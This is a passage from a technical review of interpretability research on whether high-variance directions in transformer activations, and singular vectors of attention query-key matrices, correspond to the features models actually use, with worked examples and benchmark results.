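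The restricted model therefore depends on the leading eigenspace of the token covariance as a whole. This is a weak form of the claim about leading eigenvectors, because any learned model would have trouble with inputs along directions that were always zero in training. Training with variances of 1 in some directions and 0.1 in others would better test whether the model relies more on high-variance directions. The ten training directions had equal variance, so the experiment also cannot show whether the model would rank them.

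Hill and colleagues considered whether the model might project its inputs onto the training subspace and then apply least squares. The model's errors on mixed inputs did not match those of this procedure. But a model can ignore the perpendicular directions and still differ from projected least squares. For example, suppose the inputs' components in the training subspace and perpendicular to it are both halved. For long prompts, linear attention trained on the subspace would ignore the perpendicular component, but its answer would be only a quarter of the one from projected least squares, because the inverse covariance it learned in training would have the wrong scale for the new inputs.

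A second version of the experiment restricts the task weights instead of the inputs. The inputs are isotropic, so the token covariance has no leading eigenvectors, but the model again fails on tasks from the perpendicular subspace. Models trained on tasks from subspaces of 5, 10 and 15 dimensions needed about 5, 10 and 15 examples before their error levelled off. These models evidently learned the task subspace, as the linear theory for restricted tasks predicts, and input variance cannot explain which subspace they learned.

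### Two fixed directions in the last layer

Hill and colleagues then looked for signs of the failure in the residual stream at each input token, just before the readout, the final linear map that turns a 256-dimensional vector into one number. For each prompt, they computed the singular values and vectors of the matrix formed by these activations. In prompts from the training distribution, two singular values dominated, and their directions were almost identical across prompts. They call this fixed pair of directions a spectral signature. In prompts from the perpendicular subspace, the singular values were larger and fell off more slowly, and the leading directions varied from prompt to prompt.

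To measure how reliable the signature is, they computed a reference pair of directions from a pooled set of prompts and measured how closely each prompt's leading pair matched it. They then fitted a normal distribution to the matches for some of the prompts from the training subspace. The first two rows of the table give the share of other prompts that fell within the distribution's 95 per cent region.

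| Measure | Model trained on the subspace | Model trained on all 20 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Training-subspace prompts in the region | 94% | 91% |
| Perpendicular-subspace prompts in the region | 19% | 93% |
| Norm retained by the two directions | 98.5% | 97% |
| Mean squared change in prediction after projection | 0.195 | 0.09 |

The 94 per cent figure is close to what the method guarantees, since the region should contain about 95 per cent of similar prompts. The comparison between 19 and 93 per cent is more informative. Perpendicular prompts lack the signature only in the model that never saw such inputs in training, so the signature's absence depends on the training distribution as well as the prompts.

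These two directions are eigenvectors of the hidden-state covariance, which training shapes, and not of the token covariance. They lie in the 256-dimensional activation space, whereas the inputs have 20 dimensions. They also cannot be copies of two leading input directions, because all ten directions of the training subspace had equal variance. The model trained on isotropic inputs has a similar pair, although its input covariance has no preferred directions.

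The pair of singular vectors may have a simpler explanation. The readout produces one number, so the last layer needs only one direction along which the activation varies with the answer. The second direction could come from a constant vector shared by all tokens, since the singular vectors are computed from raw activations. Hill and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it would fit both models.

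The readout depends on these directions. For prompts from the training subspace, the first two singular vectors account for about 90 per cent of the readout vector's squared norm, and the next eight for less than 1 per cent. Two random directions in 256 dimensions would account for 0.8 per cent on average, so the alignment is far above chance. High variance alone would not guarantee this alignment. For perpendicular prompts, the first two account for only 35 per cent.

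Hill and colleagues tested more directly whether the models use the reference pair by projecting the final activations onto it and comparing predictions before and after. For the restricted model, the mean squared change in predictions was 0.195, about 2 per cent of the target w·x's variance of 10 on these prompts. For the unrestricted model, whose target has variance 20, the change was under 0.5 per cent of the variance.

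Because the readout is linear, the same numbers also give the result of removing the two directions instead. Apart from any constant term in the readout, the restricted model's output would then have a mean square of only 0.195, far too small to follow the target. The two directions are therefore both nearly sufficient and necessary at this point in the network, and by that standard they are features.

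The rest of the activation still matters for precision. On ordinary prompts with 40 examples, Garg and colleagues' model had a squared error of about 0.012 before division by 20. If the unrestricted model is about as accurate, a change of 0.09 is several times its error. Projection preserves most of the prediction but probably loses much of the accuracy the model achieves late in a prompt.

The experiment tests the last layer, where the model has already combined the examples with the query and the two directions carry the result. It therefore does not show which input directions the earlier layers used to estimate the task. Projecting the inputs or the early activations would test this more directly.

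The paper also reports a significant correlation between a prompt's match with the reference pair and the model's loss. The paper pools prompts from the training subspace with prompts from the perpendicular one, and these groups differ in both match and loss, so the correlation can arise even if match does not predict loss within either group. The correlation supports using the signature to detect unfamiliar prompts, as Hill and colleagues propose, but it is not evidence that losing the signature causes the errors.

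## Why the directions with most variance need not be the ones used

In the regression transformers, two directions accounted for nearly all of the final activation and most of the prediction. But a high-variance direction can go unused, as the leading eigenvector did in linear attention when the tasks did not depend on it. Most of the further evidence concerns the hidden-state covariance of networks trained on other tasks. It tests whether high variance implies use in general, and does not change the exact results for linear attention.

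### An easy and a hard feature

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small multilayer perceptron to compute two properties of a string of 32 bits. The easy output copies one bit. The hard output is the parity of four other bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The remaining 27 bits are noise. By the end of training, the network computes both outputs perfectly on held-out inputs.

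*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) measures how strongly the network represents each property by using linear regression to predict the last hidden layer's activations from the property's value. The easy property explains over 50 per cent of the variance in the activations, and the hard one explains around 5 per cent. These shares do not overlap, because the two properties are statistically independent. On a plot of the first two principal components, the activations form two clusters that match the two values of the easy property, and the hard property has no visible influence.

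The network nevertheless uses both directions, so both count as features. The 2024 study computed the difference between the activations predicted with a property present and with it absent, then added multiples of this vector to the activations or subtracted them. A large enough step along the easy direction flipped the easy answer for every test input without changing any hard answer. The hard direction worked the same way, except that extremely large steps also changed easy answers.

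Smaller steps were enough to flip the hard answer than the easy one. A property that is present half the time adds variance equal to a quarter of the squared length of its difference vector, so a tenfold gap in variance makes the easy property's vector about 3.2 times as long as the hard one's. The readout is correspondingly more sensitive to the hard direction. Because the readout is linear and has two outputs, it responds to at most two directions, however much the activations vary along the others.

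If the input bits are independent and equally likely to take either value, the inputs have the same variance in every direction, so the imbalance in variance arises inside the network.

### What gives a feature its variance

The order of learning explains part of the gap in variance between the easy and hard properties. The network learns the easy property almost at once, and a linear readout can recover it with at least 98 per cent accuracy even from an untrained copy of the network. The easy property's variance keeps growing long after the network gets every easy answer right, especially while the network is improving fastest on the hard ones. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard property first, the gap narrowed but did not close.

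Another part of the explanation is that a network can compute a nonlinear property in several ways. To compute whether exactly one of x and y is 1, it can combine "x or y" with "not both", or combine "x but not y" with "y but not x". These methods leave different patterns in the activations, and a regression on the final answer misses some of them. The 2024 study therefore also measured the variance explained by all possible patterns of the relevant bits. Using this broader measure alone left a large gap, but also training the hard property first removed the gap and sometimes slightly reversed it. The 5 per cent figure understates how much activity goes into computing the hard answer.

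Rare properties also account for less variance than common ones. In one experiment, some properties were present in half of the inputs and others in a tenth, and the network learned all of them perfectly. The difference in variance comes partly from frequency alone. A binary property present with probability p adds variance in proportion to p(1 − p), so a rare property would have only 36 per cent of a common one's variance even if both moved the activations equally far.

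The bias sometimes favours harder properties. Residual convolutional networks trained on images of single objects represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour faster. Perceptrons trained with the Adam optimizer and moderate dropout slightly favoured the hard property. In transformers, answers earlier in the output sequence generally got more variance. A feature's variance therefore depends on details of training and architecture that have little to do with how much the network needs that feature.

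### Simplified keys and queries

Keeping only the leading components can remove a whole ability. Lampinen and colleagues tested this on the last hidden layer of their network. Its answers about the easy property were still perfect when they kept two principal components, but its answers about the hard property were at chance when they kept fewer than four. The loss is obvious here because the network has separate outputs for the two properties. In a model with one kind of output, the loss may not show up on ordinary test data.

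Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found such a case in transformers trained on strings of nested brackets. The strings had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten levels deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model must find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Its first layer appears to compute the nesting depth, and the single head in its second layer uses the depth to find that bracket.

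The study collected the second layer's keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences and computed the singular vectors of the combined set. It projected every key and query onto the first few singular vectors before calculating attention. With four dimensions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on strings whose bracket patterns had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. On deeper strings, even with eight dimensions, the simplified model performed poorly on some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled. The leading components seem to capture coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and to miss finer distinctions.

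The same problem appeared in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Friedman and colleagues simplified one head at a time, keeping 16 of its 64 dimensions. The largest losses came from simplifying a head that helps to complete names used earlier in the code. The model kept 75 per cent of its correct predictions for these names in Java, but as few as 61 per cent in other programming languages. The head behaves like an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed. Other researchers have linked induction heads to the emergence of in-context learning, so this result is a direct reason for caution about using leading components to explain it.

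No clear gap appeared on more deeply nested Java functions, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the right bracket. The choice of data may also explain part of the gap elsewhere, since the singular vectors came only from training sequences and a direction that varies mainly on unfamiliar inputs could not rank highly. Including such inputs might help, but Friedman and colleagues point out that an important feature could still have too little variance to be kept.

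Rescaling can also change how key and query directions rank by variance without changing the model's behaviour. The attention score sums the products of matching key and query coordinates, so in a head like these, doubling the keys along one axis and halving the queries along it leaves every score unchanged. If both variances were 1, their sum rises from 2 to 4.25, and this axis can replace one with a sum of 3 as the leading component. The rescaling does not affect the product of the key and query matrices, which is one reason to look for features in the attention weights instead.

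### Attention sinks and very large activations

In large language models, some of the most prominent directions come from attention sinks. These are tokens, often the first in the text, that receive a large share of the attention regardless of their meaning. A head's softmax weights must sum to one, so some tokens receive attention even when none are relevant.

Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, explain how a sink can produce a leading eigenvector. Let A be the matrix of attention weights, V the matrix of value vectors and Y = AV the head's output. The paper analyses the matrix

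C = YYᵀ/d,

where d is the number of coordinates. This covariance is between token positions, so its eigenvectors are patterns over the positions in a text, not directions in activation space. If the value vectors are uncorrelated and have variance σ² in every coordinate, the expected value of C is

σ² Σⱼ aⱼaⱼᵀ,

where aⱼ is the column of A that holds the attention each position pays to token j. A sink has a long column and therefore adds a large term. Suppose that each token in a 512-token text gives half its attention to the first token and half to itself. A single eigenvector then accounts for half of the total, even though the attention pattern is the same for every text.

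The matrices YYᵀ and YᵀY have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so a dominant pattern over positions comes with a dominant direction in activation space. In this example, the direction is close to the value vector of the first token, which the head adds to every position. Ordinary principal component analysis subtracts the mean first, which removes the constant part of this addition and leaves only the part that varies because some positions attend to that token more than others do.

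Measurements on Qwen-1B, a small language model, fit this account. Kim and colleagues measured how much of the leading eigenvector lies in the span of the sink columns. The squared overlap was 0.64 for the raw covariance, where chance is about 0.003. It fell to 0.062, still far above chance, when they first centred and standardised each coordinate. They also shuffled the value vectors among the positions while keeping the attention weights fixed. The standardised overlap rose to 0.196, whereas it should have fallen if it depended on a special value vector at the sink. The attention pattern alone can therefore produce the alignment.

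Sinks explain only part of the dominant structure. When the paper left out the first token and removed the subspace of the other sinks, the largest eigenvalue fell by about 19 per cent. Excluding the first token from an analysis does not exclude every sink, and over 40 per cent of these other sinks were delimiters such as full stops, commas and line breaks.

Very large activations often accompany sinks, and they affect the hidden-state covariance directly. The largest coordinate that Kim and colleagues observed in Qwen-1B was 17,536, on the first token at layer 8. If that coordinate were zero on the other 511 tokens, its variance would be about 600,000, which would be 98 per cent of the total even if 10,000 other coordinates each had a variance of 1. The leading component would then mainly separate the first token from the rest. Activations like this may also explain the dominant component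 in the middle layers of Pythia-160M.

A model does not need such strong sinks to predict text well. The paper compared two Pythia models of about 410 million parameters, trained on the same 15 billion tokens, one with a learned gate that scales down the output of attention. The gate cut average attention to the first token from 8.4 to 1.3 per cent and the average largest activation from 320 to 67. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 29.5 to 28.0. Deleting the sink directions from a model that was trained with them could still worsen its predictions, because later layers may rely on them.

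### Results on benchmarks

Two benchmarks compare principal components with other methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) looked for directions that represent named concepts in two Gemma-2 models. It used 500 concepts at each of four model layers, with 144 labelled examples per concept, half positive (containing the concept) and half negative. The principal component method centres the activations of the positive examples and takes their first principal component. Difference in means subtracts the average negative activation from the average positive one. Sparse autoencoders rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large learned dictionary.

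The detection score is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so random guessing would give 0.5. For steering, the experimenters add the direction to the model's activations while it writes. Another language model then rates the text from 0 to 2 on each of concept presence, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and these three ratings are combined into one score.

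| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The first component did poorly on both tests. Wu and colleagues computed it from the positive examples after subtracting their mean, which discards what those examples have in common. They found no significant difference when they computed it from all the examples, where the concept itself contributes to the variance. Other differences between the texts evidently contributed more.

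The linear probe matched difference in means at detection but steered the model slightly worse than the first principal component did. So a direction can reliably indicate a concept without being a good way to make the model express it.

The autoencoder scores depend strongly on how the experimenters choose dictionary entries. Choosing them with the training labels raised detection to 0.917 but did not improve steering. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports much better steering on the same benchmark with a different supervised procedure, close to that of LoRA, a light form of finetuning. The principal component method in *AxBench* always used the first component, so the experimenters had no such choice to make.

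*MIB* (Mueller and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests where a model stores an intermediate result, such as the carried digit in an addition. The experimenter runs the model on 17 + 25 but chooses parts of its activation to replace with their values from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If those parts store the carried digit, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of replacements that produce the predicted answer.

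A learned mask selects which coordinates, principal components or autoencoder features to replace. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead trains a new subspace to replace. The first four rows of the table come from multiple-choice science questions and the last two from addition. Each cell gives the average over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Model and stored result | Coordinates | Principal components | Autoencoder features | DAS |
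|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, answer | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) | 88 (94) |
| Gemma-2, position of answer | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 76 (88) |
| Llama-3.1, answer | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 88 (99) |
| Llama-3.1, position of answer | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 74 (84) |
| Gemma-2, carried digit | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 31 (35) |
| Llama-3.1, carried digit | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 54 (65) |

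Principal components beat autoencoder features by 8 to 17 points on the science questions and roughly tied with them on addition. But principal components did very poorly on a separate multiple-choice task in the benchmark. They generally did no better than the model's plain coordinates.

These successes provide little evidence about the leading components. A full set of principal components is only a rotation of the activation space, so it loses no information. The mask selects components by their effect on the answer, regardless of their variance. The results show that principal components can be useful axes for a supervised search.

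*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial gains over these baselines on the same benchmark from nonlinear ways of dividing up an activation. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) still use variance but measure it locally, dividing activation space into up to 32,000 regions, each with its own mean and ten directions of variation. On localization, their method outperforms the unsupervised baselines, and it beats the mask over plain coordinates on five of eight tasks.

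A global covariance can easily miss local structure, because it equals the average covariance within regions plus the covariance of the region means. For example, if a direction has variance 100 in one of 32,000 equally common regions and does not vary anywhere else, its total variance is about 0.003, so it would rank near the bottom. A region's location can also matter, not only the directions in which it varies. In steering tests by Shafran and colleagues, moving activations towards region means usually worked better than using autoencoder features.

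### Principal components as hypotheses

The main argument for principal component analysis is that it needs no labels or additional training. It can also suggest a structure that nobody thought to look for. Barez and colleagues trace its use on neural networks to Elman, who in 1991 followed the hidden states of a recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word. Wu and colleagues call its better-than-chance detection impressive for an unsupervised method.

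The directions with most variance can also be real features. In the parity network, the easy direction dominated the variance and controlled the easy answer. Lampinen and colleagues defend the analysis of representations on these grounds, and argue that the bias mainly threatens claims to understand a system completely. In principle, representations could reveal much less about the computation. Their extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data that has no simple readable form. They note that it is too slow for many practical uses, so training may favor simpler representations.

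*Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues, 2026) counts a higher share of variance in the top two components as evidence of more interpretable features in image models. But a network with one enormous activation on one token would also score very well on this measure, so a high share is not by itself evidence of interpretable features.

Lampinen and colleagues point out that an intervention can confirm that a leading direction matters without revealing the directions the analysis missed, so testing only the directions the analysis identifies is not enough. A strong intervention can also overwhelm other mechanisms and make the chosen direction look like the only cause. In the parity network, removing the easy direction would disrupt the easy answer and seem to confirm the analysis. Keeping only the first two components and checking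 both answers reveals the missing feature.

In the bracket model, even that check would pass on familiar strings, so the test also needs inputs that the model can't answer correctly without the weaker directions. In in-context regression, the experimenter can choose such inputs. In the two-coordinate example, the answer to a prompt with w = (1, −1) depends only on the weaker direction.

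## Finding features from attention weights and from contrasted covariances

Principal component analysis of a model's activations doesn't account for what the next layer does with them. An attention head's weights determine which directions in the tokens can change its attention, so examining them is a more direct way to look for features. One method takes the singular vectors of these weights. Another compares averages of queries and keys under conditions that differ in one known variable. Both can find a feature in a direction with little variance, but neither shows by itself that the model's answer depends on that direction.

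### Singular vectors of the query-key matrix

A head gives a query token r and a key token s the score rᵀΩs, where Ω combines its query and key weights into one matrix. Singular value decomposition writes Ω as a sum of terms σₖuₖvₖᵀ. The directions uₖ are perpendicular to one another, as are the directions vₖ, and σₖ is the strength of each pair. The score becomes

rᵀΩs = Σₖ σₖ (r·uₖ)(vₖ·s).

A term contributes only if the query token has a component along uₖ and the key token has one along vₖ, so each pair may be two features that the head matches. In linear attention trained from small weights, these pairs were eigenvectors of the token covariance, but the formula doesn't require this.

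Researchers noticed that these vectors were useful before they could explain why. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition*, found that the features GPT-2 small's heads use to communicate often involve only a few singular vectors. *Talking Heads* (2024) found low-rank channels between heads several layers apart, and showed that intervening on these channels made a model better at recalling items from a list. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, then investigated when and why singular vectors should match features.

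### A model with known features

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so Franco, Loughridge and Crovella built a small model in which they could observe the features directly. It has 20 features, each with its own direction in a ten-dimensional space. A token is the sum of these directions, weighted by random strengths. The model learns directions that let it recover the strengths from the token. At the same time, an attention head learns to attend when the query token contains one chosen feature and the key token contains the feature chosen to pair with it.

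Without the head, the features form ten pairs of opposite directions, evenly spread over the space. With a head trained to respond to one pair of features, Ω has a single large singular value, and the corresponding singular vectors align with those two features. In a larger run with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head has to match 20 pairs, and all 40 features align with singular vectors.

The singular values followed the target scores the experimenters assigned to the pairs. In a run with four pairs, the pair with the highest target score also aligned first. Linear attention similarly learned one direction at a time, with the order depending on variance and the task. Here all features occur equally often and have the same range of strengths, so the order comes from their importance to the head.

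Singular vectors are perpendicular to each other, so several features can align with them only if those features are nearly perpendicular too. In this model the features can move during training, and the ones the head needs become perpendicular to the rest, which makes all the strengths easier to recover. Franco and colleagues prove a version of this for two feature pairs, with the head fixed and one pair already aligned. If a perpendicular arrangement also achieves the lowest attention loss, the remaining key feature must become perpendicular to the aligned key feature.

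In the larger run, 40 perpendicular features take up 40 of the 50 dimensions, leaving ten for the other 60 features. A language model with far more features than dimensions cannot make them all perpendicular, although each head may need only a few.

### Correlated features

The main theorem assumes that the features are fixed and only the head is trained. The columns of X are the features that can occur in query tokens, and the columns of Y are those that can occur in key tokens. Their covariances are Σ_X = XXᵀ and Σ_Y = YYᵀ. The ideal head would give a score of 1 to one chosen pair, x₁ and y₁, and 0 to every other pair. When there are more features than dimensions, usually no matrix can do this exactly.

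Franco and colleagues therefore train against a target head with

Ω = α(Σ_X⁻¹x₁)(Σ_Y⁻¹y₁)ᵀ,

which, up to the scale α, is the least-squares approximation to the ideal. They prove that only this matrix minimises the training loss. Matching the target's attention forces the scores to agree up to a constant, and the tokens vary in enough directions to make the two matrices equal. The trained singular vectors are thus proportional to Σ_X⁻¹x₁ and Σ_Y⁻¹y₁. The inverses come from the choice of target, and the theorem shows that a head trained through softmax would recover them.

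In this setting, the covariance of the key tokens is a multiple of Σ_Y. If the features are evenly spread, this covariance has no leading eigenvector, yet the singular vectors match the chosen features exactly. If the features are unevenly spread, the inverse turns the singular vectors away from directions of high variance.

For example, take ten key features of length 1 in two dimensions. Eight lie along the first axis, one along (1, 1) and one along (1, −1), so Σ_Y = diag(9, 1). A head trained to detect the feature along (1, 1) has a key-side singular vector proportional to (1, 9). The squared cosine of this vector is 0.61 with the feature, 0.99 with the second axis, which has low variance, and 0.01 with the first axis, which is the leading eigenvector. The small overlap with the first axis reduces false matches with the eight features there. Multiplying (1, 9) by Σ_Y gives (9, 9), which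 recovers the feature's direction.

A second theorem guarantees approximate alignment when the features are nearly evenly spread. It measures unevenness by c, the largest relative deviation of the eigenvalues of Σ_X or Σ_Y from their average. If c is the same for queries and keys, the bound is informative only when c is below about 0.11, and c is 0.8 in the example. To estimate c for GPT-2 small, Franco and colleagues used 24,576 sparse autoencoder directions per layer as a stand-in for the model's features. Their estimates ranged from 10 to 55, so the theorem gives no guarantee of alignment for GPT-2 small.

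They tested larger values of c by fixing the features in their small model, stretching them along one random direction and training only the head. The average cosine between a feature and its best-matching singular vector stayed above 0.75 (0.56 when squared), even when c was near the highest values measured in GPT-2.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the score uses the best match among all ten singular vectors, even those with small singular values. A random direction would have an average squared cosine of about 0.38 with the best of ten. The stretching also makes features resemble one another. At c = 50, a typical feature has about 85 per cent of its squared length along the stretched direction, so one singular vector near that direction would match many features. For a single pair, the theorem's formula gives a squared cosine of only about 0.18 between a typical feature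 and the singular vector that detects it. Multiplying the singular vectors by Σ_X before comparing them improved the match, as the theorem predicts, but doing this in a language model requires estimating Σ_X.

### Sparse attention decomposition

Researchers can test a prediction of alignment without knowing the features. If a head attends to a token because of one or two matched features, only one or two terms of the decomposed score should be large. Franco and colleagues call this sparse attention decomposition. Since softmax depends on differences between scores, they decompose relative attention, a token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. In the small model, the decomposition became sparse during training when the chosen features were present, and stayed much less sparse when they were absent.

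The test in language models used indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", and the model should continue with "Mary". In Pythia-160M, Franco and colleagues tracked how 12 heads that earlier work had linked to the task processed one such prompt over the course of training. By the end, reconstructing the relative attention typically took only one to four of the 64 singular vectors. The number was also small in most cases in GPT-2, over 128 prompts.

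This count can make attention look sparser than it is. It is the size of the smallest set of terms whose sum reaches the total, so one large positive term can be enough when other terms cancel. With terms of 5, 4, −4 and −3, the relative attention is 2 and the count is 1, although all four terms are large. A second measure, the squared average size of the terms divided by their average square, avoids this problem. It is 1 when all terms have equal size and 1/n when only one of n terms is nonzero. For the four terms above, it is 0.97. This measure also fell during Pythia's training, which is better evidence of sparsity than the fall in the count.

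Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values removed this fall. The sparsity therefore depends on the directions, and a few large singular values cannot explain it. The largest terms often came from some of the smallest singular values, which is possible only if the tokens have large components along the corresponding directions. Ranking directions by singular value would miss these directions. Franco and colleagues do not test whether they are leading eigenvectors of the hidden-state covariance.

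Sparse decomposition can have causes other than alignment between singular vectors and features. Relative attention subtracts what the keys have in common, but a component shared by every query remains and could make one term dominate. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some singular vectors may align with directions that are over-represented among the features. They did not check features directly in either language model, so their results for those models are consistent with alignment but do not prove it.

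In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat singular vectors as features in a study of ten language models. They measure how informative a word is by how much it changes the model's answers to 150 questions. More informative words have larger components along the input-side singular vectors of the matrix that determines what an attention head copies. This is a correlation, and showing that the model uses these vectors would require an intervention.

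### Removing individual signals

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence with a method called ACC++. The method splits a token's residual stream into the outputs of earlier heads and layers, then projects each output onto each singular vector of the head under study to get candidate signals. It removes these signals from the attention calculation, largest contributions first, until the head's attention to the chosen token falls below a threshold. For indirect object identification, the threshold was 2.5 times the attention each token would get if the head's attention were spread evenly.

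Most of the signals ACC++ selected used a single singular direction, so it had to remove little to lower the attention. This is informative because removing enough of any token would eventually lower it. In a separate test, removing or amplifying these signals changed task performance more than doing the same to random signals, even though removal barely changed the residual stream (the cosine similarity before and after was about 0.99). This test provides causal evidence that some low-dimensional signals affect the answer, which sparsity alone cannot provide.

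The directions that matter also depend on the prompt. When the correct name comes second in the opening clause, one of GPT-2's heads receives a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". It receives markedly different signals when the correct name comes first. The head's singular vectors are the same in both cases, so a fixed ranking of them would not show which ones the head is using.

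ACC++ needs no labelled examples or altered prompts, but the signals it finds must be interpreted separately. Franco, Rohr and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from the texts where it was strongest, and another model judge whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. The description passed a statistical test for 63 per cent of signals in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B. A description that passes predicts the signal better than chance, but is far from fully explaining it.

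### Subtracting one covariance from another

A researcher who already knows which variable to look for can use a more targeted method. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compare query-key pairs that match on a chosen variable with pairs that do not, keeping everything else the same. For a head's query vector q and key vector k, they compute

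ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻, with C⁺ = E[qkᵀ | match] and C⁻ = E[qkᵀ | mismatch].

To see why the subtraction works, suppose that queries and keys depend linearly on two independent variables with mean zero:

q = Q₁z₁ + Q₂z₂ and k = K₁z₁′ + K₂z₂′.

The cross terms average to zero, so each average has one part from z₁ and one from z₂. If z₂ and z₂′ are related in the same way in both conditions, the part Q₂E[z₂z₂′ᵀ]K₂ᵀ is the same in both averages and cancels. This leaves

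ΔC = Q₁(E[z₁z₁′ᵀ | match] − E[z₁z₁′ᵀ | mismatch])K₁ᵀ.

The singular vectors of ΔC then give the directions that carry z₁ in the queries and in the keys. Lee and colleagues keep just enough of these to account for 99 per cent of the sum of squared singular values.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a head's queries and keys have two coordinates. The first is 3 or −3, depending on the prompt's topic, and is the same for every query and key in that prompt. The second is 1 or −1, depending on an item's category, and varies within the prompt. Each coordinate's two values are equally likely, and topic and category are independent.

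| Average over many prompts | Matrix | Leading direction |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of the keys | diag(9, 1) | Topic |
| C⁺, categories match | diag(9, 1) | Topic |
| C⁻, categories differ | diag(9, −1) | Topic |
| ΔC | diag(0, 2) | Category |

Topic accounts for 90 per cent of the variance of the keys but has no effect on attention. A matching key has a score of 9 + 1 = 10 and a mismatched key a score of 9 − 1 = 8. Topic contributes the 9 in both scores, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output. The difference of 2 comes from category and, without further scaling, gives a matching key about 7.4 times the attention of a mismatched one. The leading eigenvector of the plain covariance is therefore a nuisance direction, topic, and contrasting the covariances recovers category, the feature that affects attention.

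The singular vectors of Ω would not help here. If the queries and keys are copies of the tokens, Ω is the identity, so every direction is a singular vector with the same singular value. The distinction between topic and category has to come from the data.

How well the contrast works depends on the choice of pairs. If the query and key came from prompts on different topics in a sixth of the mismatched pairs, the topic entry of C⁻ would fall from 9 to 6, ΔC would be diag(3, 2), and topic would again be the leading direction.

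A clean contrast can also find a direction that doesn't affect attention. The average difference in score between matching and mismatched pairs is the trace of ΔC, which equals Σₖ σₖ(uₖ·vₖ). If the queries encode category in one coordinate and the keys in another, ΔC has a nonzero singular value but its trace is zero, so the average score is the same whether or not the categories match. Researchers still need an intervention to check that the head uses what the contrast finds.

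Lee and colleagues first tested the method on a small model with known variables, 32-dimensional tokens and an attention head of dimension 8 or 16. Each item carried two hidden variables and a label, and the query specified both variables of the item to find. The method recovered the number of dimensions of each variable when the two together fit within the head, but not reliably when they needed more dimensions than the head had.

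### Semantic categories in language models

Lee and colleagues then studied Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. For semantic categories, they wrote 2,000 prompts that each listed items of several kinds, such as fruits, animals and vehicles, and then named one kind. They chose the three heads that attended most strongly to items of the named kind compared with the other items. The contrast for each of five categories was one-dimensional, giving a five-dimensional subspace. Queries and keys for the same category had similar positions in this subspace.

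To test whether attention depends on this subspace, they took items of different categories and swapped only the parts of their keys that lie in it. In 1,000 test prompts, this moved much more attention from items of the named category to items of another than the same swap in a random five-dimensional subspace did. Some attention did not move, so the heads must also use other features.

### Binding information from the prompt

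A model can store general knowledge in its weights, including categories such as fruit and animal. Binding is closer to in-context learning. For example, a model might be told that the hat is in box O and the jam is in box Z, and then asked which box contains the jam. The model cannot have the answer stored in its weights, because the pairing of jam with box Z exists only in that prompt.

A model could find the box by its position in the list or by the identity of the object. Lee and colleagues tested both possibilities with 3,000 prompts, each containing nine objects and nine boxes. They studied nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for a random choice.

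For position, they compared the box in the same place in the list as the requested object with boxes in other places. They asked about the same object in every prompt and shuffled the order, so the object's identity could not explain the difference. For identity, they changed only the object in the question and compared the keys of the correct boxes for the original and altered questions. Position usually took two or three dimensions, and identity nine or ten.

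Changing the keys within either subspace moved some of the attention from the correct box to another, and changing both moved most of it. The position subspace also worked for objects that the researchers had not asked about when computing it. The heads therefore use the same directions from prompt to prompt, while the prompt determines each box's coordinates along them. This is causal evidence about where the heads attend, but it does not show how much each head contributes to the final answer.

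Changing random subspaces of the same dimension had negligible effects, though these subspaces contain much less variance than the position directions. Lee and colleagues also found position in the first few principal components of the queries and keys, so high-variance directions can also be the ones the model uses for information taken from the prompt. Plain principal component analysis would have found the position feature without any labels, but it would not have shown how many dimensions the feature occupied or which components encoded identity. Contrasting the covariances showed both, but only because the researchers knew in advance which two variables to compare.

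Lee and colleagues also split each raw attention score into a part from position, a part from identity and a remainder. This is attribution, since it divides up a score without changing the model. In the two-dimensional example, the same kind of split would assign 9 of the 10 points in a matching key's score to topic, although removing topic would leave attention unchanged. When the position and identity subspaces overlap, the split also depends on which part the researcher subtracts first.

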